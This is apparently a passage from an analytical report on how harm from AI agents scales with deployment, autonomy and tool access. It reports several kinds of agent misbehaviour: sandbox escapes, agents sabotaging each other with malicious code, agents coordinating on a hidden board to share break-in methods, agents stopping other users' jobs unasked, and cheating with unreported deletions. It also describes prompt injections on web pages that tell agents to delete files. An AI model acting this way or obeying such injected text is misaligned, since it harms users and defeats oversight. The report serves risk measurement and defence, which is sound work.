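The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so its tool access stays narrow as its autonomy rises. This limit matters because errors become harder to catch and correct at each stage. At first the physician can stop a bad prescription. Later the patient may already be using the treatment when the physician spots the mistake, and in the last stage most mistakes may go unseen.

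Suppose the AI treats 50 patients a week and makes a serious mistake with one in 200, and the physician samples 10 of the 50. The AI would make a serious mistake about every four weeks. The physician would find one about every 20 weeks, after an average of five had occurred. That delay may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be much too long for chemotherapy.

Patient counts are only a proxy for evidence. At that rate, the first 100 patients would reveal no error 61% of the time, so passing them is a weak test by itself. The approach works best for narrow tasks, because the 501st acne patient will probably resemble the first 500. An office agent that starts with calendar entries and then gains access to payroll is doing a new job, and its calendar record is little evidence of how it will handle payroll. A cautious firm would require approval for everything the agent does in payroll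 and let it keep managing the calendar unsupervised.

Staged expansion also requires the ability to scale back. In November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In the company's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, California barred them from freeways. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, and kept its cars running on city streets.

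This problem did not show up in the good overall record because closed freeways account for very few of the miles. Regulators and the company could respond without waiting for an injury, and they could withdraw one permission instead of shutting down the service. A firm can do the same with an agent if it keeps the agent's permissions separate and decides beforehand which events will lead it to withdraw each one. It should also expect to withdraw a permission from every copy at once, since copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake.

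### Learning by waiting or by use

A firm that limits deployment until it has evidence may never get that evidence, because some problems appear only in use. Economists disagree about how much this matters. *Regulating transformative technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, however much people use it, and finds that adoption should be gradual. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes instead that people learn from use. This generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals harms sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption later.

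A small example shows how the assumption changes the answer. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. A year of full use is worth $10 million if the technology is safe and does $60 million of damage if it is unsafe. A regulator is planning for two years and will ban the technology as soon as it learns of the danger. The table gives the expected total over both years, assuming that any use in the first year is enough to show whether the technology is safe.

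| Use in the first year | If passing time reveals the danger | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $0 |
| A tenth of full use | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |
| Full use | $4 million | $4 million |

Waiting is the best choice if the passage of time alone will show whether the technology is dangerous. If only using the technology can show this, a regulator that waits learns nothing, and it never allows the technology because full use would lose $4 million on average. A small trial is nearly as good as waiting in the first case and is the best choice in the second, which is a good argument for expanding use in stages. The argument fails if the danger appears only at full scale, for instance because thousands of agents interact, or if a trial carries most of the risk, as it would with a model that can escape from its test environment.

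*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and cannot scale it back down. The firm is more willing than society to take the risk because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator.

They prove that the best rule in this setting is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given only what it knows. It forbids the firm to go further, charges nothing below that level, and moves the cap as it learns more. No other rule has a better worst case, whatever the firm may learn and however eager it is. The intuition is that a firm that knows no more than the regulator can't do better for society than the regulator's own choice. If an eager firm stays below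 the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society should want it to slow down too. This is also the only rule with the same guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show in *Robust Technology Regulation* that a tax on development can go badly wrong when harms are rare and extreme. In their model, which puts no upper limit on possible losses, each period without a disaster makes the firm just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. A cap prevents this as long as it depends on the regulator's evidence and not the firm's, so a regulator that wants to set one for AI agents needs its own access to tests and incident reports.

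The assumption that nobody can scale back fits the spread of knowledge about how to build a model better than it fits permissions, which California scaled back for Waymo. Gans's argument for learning from use is stronger when permissions can be scaled back and early harm is small, as with the acne pilot. Amodei's pacing plan is meant to allow both kinds of learning, since people would keep using and studying current models while stronger ones are delayed. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting gives people time to make a technology safer, for instance through safety research or new laws, and that their result still holds when this is taken into account.

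### Lost benefits and rivals who do not wait

Limiting deployment can also harm people. Amodei says one reason he wants fast progress is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes also holds on freeways, its cars would have 18 injury crashes there for every 100 with human drivers. A freeway ban that moved those trips to human drivers would then cause more injuries than it prevented, unless the construction closures were a sign of a much more serious fault.

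A regulator can reduce this drawback by restricting only the dangerous activity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional form of pacing for automated AI research. The first step would be careful analysis of which activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications or making further research safer. IFP argues that this need not slow innovation overall and could still leave AI improving much faster than it does today. The threshold would be hard to set, since IFP itself says that both the speed-up from automated research and its risks are poorly understood.

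Competitors are a harder problem because a firm can limit only its own agents. A firm that limits its refund agents prevents their mistakes whatever its rivals do, unless its customers move to those rivals. If a third of the forgone work goes to a competitor whose agents make three times as many errors per task, and those errors are equally costly, total harm doesn't fall. Even a perfectly safe frontier developer can't prevent a catastrophe that another developer causes.

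The commercial pressure is strong. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which they need to earn back. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to the same pressure. According to Parekh, Amodei says leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead.

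Häggström rejects this as an excuse. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a leading company that races to set a good example also pushes others to race. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if a company slowed down and its competitors did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. Which side is right depends on how much one company's restraint slows the others, and nobody has measured that.

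Limits that apply to every developer would avoid the dilemma. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But those limits require governments to act, and President Trump, who wrote in September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", has said he won't slow AI down.

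## Whether harm grows faster than deployment volume

The four positions differ partly on how harm grows with volume. A firm that spends according to expected harm often measures an error rate in a small deployment and multiplies it by its planned volume. A firm that reserves a share of running costs for safety increases that spending in proportion to volume. A firm that expands in stages treats a good record at one stage as evidence for the next. All three approaches are safer if thirty times as many actions do only thirty times as much harm.

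Suppose the illustrative firm spends a fixed share of its running costs on safety, which comes to $3,200 a day. On the cautious curve, where doubling the spending halves the harm, about $3,100 of harm a day remains. The firm then takes thirty times as many actions with the same tools, so its safety budget rises to $96,000. If harm before safeguards also rises thirtyfold, the remaining harm is still $3,100 a day. If it rises with the square of volume, it grows 900-fold, and about $94,000 of harm a day remains. On this curve, a constant share holds harm steady only in the first case. On the exponential curve, $96,000 would be plenty in both cases, so whether a constant share is enough also depends on how well safeguards scale.

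### Many independent chances

If each action has a chance p of a serious uncaught error, and errors are independent, n actions produce n × p errors on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the firm's rate of one error per million actions, this gives 18% a day at 200,000 actions and 99.8% at 6 million.

A firm pays for every error, so its ordinary losses depend on the average number of errors. That number rises thirtyfold, while the chance of at least one error rises only about fivefold, from 18% to 99.8%.

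For catastrophes, the chance of at least one matters more than the expected number, since the first may end the business or do irreparable damage. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one in a year is 0.7% at 200,000 actions a day and 20% at 6 million. Over ten years, those chances rise to 7% and 89%. The chance grows almost in proportion to volume while it is small, then levels off because it can't exceed 100%. Independent errors therefore never make harm grow faster than volume.

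### Forecasting failures that tests miss

A firm needs to know p to do this arithmetic, and a test may be too small to reveal it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a forbidden request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of 10 billion would include about a hundred.

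Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occur. (This is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the Stanford economist.) Their method has five steps:

1. Measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers the same query 1,000 times and seven answers are harmful, the probability is 0.7%. A single answer would almost certainly have looked safe.
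2. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. A probability of 0.7% has a score of −1.6.
3. Rank the queries and estimate the fraction S that reaches each score. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 reaches the highest score and 1 in 100 reaches the tenth-highest.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n reaches, which is −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back gives a probability.

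Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.7% and the tenth-worst 0.06%. If a query's score is −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability, their scores are −1.6 and −2.0. If the line through these two points still holds for larger numbers of queries, the worst query's score rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of 3.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 11%.

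The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest of a great many values follows one of three distributions, including the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail here but do not prove it.

They tested the method on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal.

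| Forecast of the worst query | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | a factor of about 50 | a factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the typical error. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a deployment look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries. Using 1,000 test queries, the Gumbel method had a typical error of a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal method.

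These 2025 results come from Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old. To save computing power, most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can reveal the same information in many other wordings. The largest simulated deployment was tiny compared with the billions of queries that popular models receive.

If all the queries come from the same source, ten times as many queries produce ten times as many harmful answers on average. The probability of the worst query rises only because there are more queries to choose from, so it isn't evidence that harm outpaces volume. A small test will often miss the rare queries that cause most of the harm. The firm then underestimates its losses, which seem to accelerate when those queries arrive. However, harm can outpace volume if somebody finds the worst query and shares it, since thousands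 of people can then repeat it.

The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it. Even with the same source, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the Gumbel forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error in the optimised-attack experiment by a factor of about 60, but they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

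*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) measures elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the model would need. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate of harmful answers is about 1 in 10,000.

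Their results also show that asking only once can miss most of the requests a model will eventually answer harmfully. One small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore measured many versions of each request, which let them predict the worst cases among versions they had held back.

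The method requires access to the model's internals and a second model that reliably recognises harmful answers. It also covers only single answers, while an agent may take hundreds of steps that depend on one another. Developers have the same difficulty with rare events. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common a behaviour will be, but the simulation gives less precise estimates when the behaviour is rare enough.

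### One flaw in every copy

Errors are correlated when thousands of agents run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on the same game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch of the code, and 18 chose the same one. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models.

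A shared flaw can cause many errors at once without raising their average number, and harm then grows faster than volume if the ability to repair damage is limited. Suppose the illustrative firm can reverse ten mistaken payments a day and loses any it doesn't reverse the same day. If its 73 errors a year at the original volume all happen on one day, it loses 63 payments. At thirty times the volume, it makes 2,190 errors on that day and loses 2,180 payments, about 35 times as many. It would have lost none if those errors had been spread evenly over the year, at six a day.

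The same can happen across an economy, because banks, courts and repair staff also have limited capacity. According to Stein, tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, so a fault shared by many agents can now cause harmful actions as well as bad text.

Something in their environment can also cause agents to misbehave. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that many agents work in the same code repository or visit the same popular website. If something there triggers bad behaviour in one agent, it may trigger it in all of them. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different model family, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

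### Agents that affect one another

The simplest reason to expect harm to grow with the square of deployment volume is that any two agents might clash. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If every pair has the same chance of a harmful clash, ten times as many agents produce 110 times as many clashes. This estimate is probably too high for most deployments, because a refund agent at one shop never interacts with a refund agent at another. The number of clashes depends on how many agents share a codebase, a budget or a calendar.

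Two studies from late 2026 compare groups of agents with a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a team of nine Claude agents (one manager and eight coders) built the same software as one agent working alone. In the main task, the software decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both, so the agents have to choose between the two goals. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

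Teams of agents usually made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a system to recommend news without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

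The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own part, and team members were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs in which agents had taken the same steps, so these steps account for 84% of the gap. They explain less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

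In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) study agents that work for different people. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one arrangement, every user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. In another, a single coordinator serves everybody. Each scenario was usually run 20 times per arrangement. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

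| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as % of the best possible | 30 | 64 |
| Programmers share a queue for adding code to a product | Value of code added in time, as % of the best possible plan | 81 | 92 |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | % of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71 | 84 |

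In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The computing budget is the most relevant setting here because the number of agents varied. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For one OpenAI model, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, up to seven times per run.

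Together, the studies are good evidence that a safety record from single agents does not carry over to groups. They are weaker evidence about how fast harm grows. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and compared only two sizes, one agent and a team of nine, which are too few to show a curve. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured lost value, such as unfinished jobs, and used different scenarios for different team sizes.

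Open conflict between agents can do more damage than poor coordination. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. The agents locked one another out and wrote malicious code to stop each other's work. The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or did not end. Harm from interactions between agents may therefore fall as models improve, even if the number of interactions keeps rising.

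Agents can also make each other more dangerous by cooperating. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board during the Hugging Face attack and passed on methods for breaking in. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were. Testing a single agent could not have measured what the group could do.

### Attackers and larger targets

An attack on one agent often works on every agent built the same way, so an attacker can develop it once and reuse it. Suppose a set of hidden instructions costs $50,000 to develop and earns $10 for each agent it hijacks. With 4,000 vulnerable agents, the attack would lose money, so an attacker seeking profit would not develop it. With 40,000, it would bring in $400,000. In this example, a tenfold increase in vulnerable agents raises the harm from zero to 40,000 hijacked agents.

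SecurityWeek reports that Google researchers searched saved copies of public web pages for known forms of hidden instructions aimed at AI agents, then used an AI model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Many of the instructions were pranks or attempts to influence search results. Malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some told the agent to delete all the files on the user's computer, but most were crude and unlikely to work.

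This confirms that attackers are interested, but it can't show that attacks are growing faster than use. If use of web-browsing agents grew by more than a third in those months, the number of malicious pages per agent action fell. The scan also counted instructions on pages, not agents that followed them, and because it searched for known patterns, it would miss new ones.

### Faster discovery and shared fixes

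Harm can also grow more slowly than volume, because heavy use reveals flaws sooner. A flaw that causes one error per million actions first appears after five days on average at 200,000 actions a day, and after four hours at 6 million. Either way, the firm suffers about one error before it learns of the flaw. If the repair then takes two days and the agents keep running, the firm can expect another 0.4 errors at the lower volume and 12 at the higher. Total errors rise about ninefold, from 1.4 to 13, while volume rises thirtyfold. If the repair were instant, the flaw would cause about one error at any volume.

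When the same model is deployed everywhere, one repair can protect every copy. In the personal-assistant setting of Paliskara and colleagues, agents often placed a group order before reading the latest messages from other agents. The researchers changed the ordering system to block checkout until the agent had read them. When they reran failed cases with Claude Opus 5, 73% honoured the user's request, compared with 46% when rerun without the change. In the clinic, giving every agent the same set of instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's.

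Repairing an agent after an error can prevent repeats, but it doesn't help if the first error is a catastrophe, or if the damage stays hidden for months, as it might with an agent that slightly miscalculates insurance claims. The repair also has to reach every copy, and nobody can force an update on people who have downloaded a model and run it themselves. New models and tools bring new flaws, so a firm that changes its agents every month may never get the full benefit of repairing the old ones.

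Assuming that harm grows in proportion to deployment volume is therefore cautious for ordinary errors that staff notice quickly, but risky for agents that share systems with many other agents or read material from strangers.

### Incident data that would settle the question

Suppose that harm follows

harm = k × V^b

where V is the number of actions and k depends on the model, its tools and its supervision. If b is 1, harm is proportional to volume, and if b is larger, harm grows faster. If ten times as many actions went with twenty times the harm, b would be about 1.3.

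Estimating b requires a count of serious incidents, their costs, and the number of actions they came from. Nobody appears to publish such a series for agents. Stein's data come closest to measuring volume, but they count tool downloads rather than how often agents use the tools. Developers and cloud companies could supply the missing usage counts from their records of model calls.

The records would also need to include the model version, the agent's permissions and how many other agents used the same systems. Large firms might look safer only because they have better staff, so the best comparison would follow the same firms as their volume rises and everything else stays the same. A developer could arrange this by raising usage limits for a randomly chosen half of its customers first.

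If the incident rate per action doubled at high volume, about 25 incidents at low volume and 50 at high volume, over equal numbers of actions, would usually be enough to detect the increase. The incidents have to be separate, though. If one faulty update causes 2,190 errors in a day, those errors share a cause, and an analyst who counted them as 2,190 incidents would be far too confident.

Catastrophes will be too rare for this method, and waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose. Near misses, such as when a safeguard stops an agent from leaving a test environment, could partly take their place. Companies would have to count these per action too, and report how hard they had looked for them, because a company that adds monitors will find more near misses even if its agents behave as before.

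## Whether better models offset wider autonomy and tool access

Newer models often make fewer serious errors per action, but people also trust them with longer tasks, fewer checks and more powerful tools. Expected harm falls only if the error rate drops by more than the combined growth in the number of actions, the share of errors that nobody catches, and the average harm per error.

The answer matters because two of the four positions imply opposite responses to a better model. A firm that spends according to expected harm can often cut its safety budget when it switches to a more reliable model. A firm that follows capability thresholds may need stronger safeguards after the same switch, because a more capable model can also do more damage.

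### How much autonomy people give agents

The most detailed data on supervision come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its models. It covers 998,481 random tool calls from the company's public platform, along with sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, where a risk of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

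| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a system is running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both scales, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest, including the theft of access keys, were security tests. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when they did not. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest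 tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled in a month and new users brought different work.

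Experienced users are less likely to approve an agent's actions in advance and more likely to interrupt it while it works. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. These figures compare users with different levels of experience, so they don't show that the average user became more trusting over time. Interrupting works well when an agent is taking a wrong approach to a long task, but it comes too late if the agent has just sent a confidential file to a customer.

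The study also has some evidence that better models can offset wider autonomy and tool access. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But a higher success rate doesn't show that an agent is safer, since it can finish its job and still delete a colleague's file along the way.

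The study covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where results are fairly easy to test. Anthropic looked at each platform call in isolation and couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one. Claude did the rating, so the scores are better for comparing groups than for measuring the risk of any one action.

Anthropic's later paper, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Its results suggest that the stakes are rising, though it doesn't update the figures for turn length or automatic approval. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on operating software, such as deploying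 or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. If the harm from an error grew only as fast as the value of the work, a modest improvement in the model would offset the increase.

### More tools that act

Stein's early 2026 study of agent tools shows a larger change in what agents can do. Most big developers let their agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Programmers publish programs called servers, each offering one or more tools. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from two websites, then removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels.

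Stein measured demand for tools by download counts, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Over 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. The share for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50%, and nearly all of these downloads were of tools that can act. General-purpose tools are harder to govern because a firm can't easily list everything an agent might do with them.

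If only action tools could cause harm, and agents made errors at a constant rate, the rise in action tools' share of use from 27% to 65% would increase the harm per tool use about 2.4-fold. Downloads grew far more, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, or 175-fold. But Stein had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. The figures also leave out tools that run on remote servers, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

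Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, and the medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The mix of an agent's actions can matter as much as their number. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, proposes weighting actions by how irreversible they are. Reading has a weight of 0, writing to a file with saved versions 0.1, sending an email 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and permanent deletion 1. Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are reading and 10% are writing to such files, for an average weight of 0.01. Its owner then lets it send emails and make payments, which become 5% of its actions each, while reading falls to 80%. The average weight rises to 0.095, so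 the agent's error rate has to fall by a factor of 9.5 to keep the weighted risk the same. Two new permissions can therefore cancel out a large improvement in the model, although the weights are judgments that a firm should adjust for its own backups and approval steps.

### Errors over long tasks

Longer tasks also use up improvements, because independent errors add up over the steps of a task just as they do over a day's actions. With an error chance of e per step, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

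(1 − e)^n

In Anthropic's June data, each prompt from a user led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

| Error rate per step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 100 steps | No error in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of failure. If users lengthen tasks to match every improvement, the share of runs that go wrong never falls.

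The same arithmetic shows why an impressive test result may not justify much autonomy. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. If its chance of failure were constant throughout a task, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but under the same assumption, a model that completes half of 50-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 43 minutes.

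Agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes. If an agent that errs in 1% of steps corrects nine in ten of its errors in time, its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37% to 90%.

But self-correction can't undo an irreversible action. Suppose 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and errors are equally likely in all actions. If the agent corrects 90% of its reversible errors, irreversible ones make up about 7% of those that remain. If it corrects 99%, they make up about 45%. Even perfect self-correction would reduce lasting errors only 125-fold, and the remaining ones would tend to do the most damage. Requiring approval for irreversible actions therefore becomes more valuable, relative to other checks, as agents get better at correcting their reversible errors.

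An uncorrected error can also lead to others. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about this problem in systems that respond to technical failures, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. If the error rate were 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% afterwards, an agent would make an average of about 0.12 errors in 10 steps and 2.5 in 100 steps. Ten times as many steps would produce about 21 times as many errors, so long tasks would be more dangerous than the constant-rate formula implies.

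People still do some of the correcting. In Anthropic's June study, among sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test, 60% still reached at least partial success when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with about 80% when the user had intermediate or better knowledge. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A firm that removes a knowledgeable person from the process may therefore lose help in recovering from problems as well as an approval step.

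### Falling failure rates

Some failure rates have dropped sharply. One Anthropic test measured how often models used credentials or files from outside their sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a roughly 12.6-fold reduction, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

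The test was probably Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. It gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful just outside. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Much of the progress therefore seems to be in what the models do after they find an opening. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, so a firm can get a large reduction without waiting for a better model.

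Models on the market at the same time also differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space, but deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for the models at the bottom of the ranking.

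| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a firm's choice of model can matter more than waiting a year for models to improve. The gap also means that an agent isn't necessarily reliable just because the best current models are.

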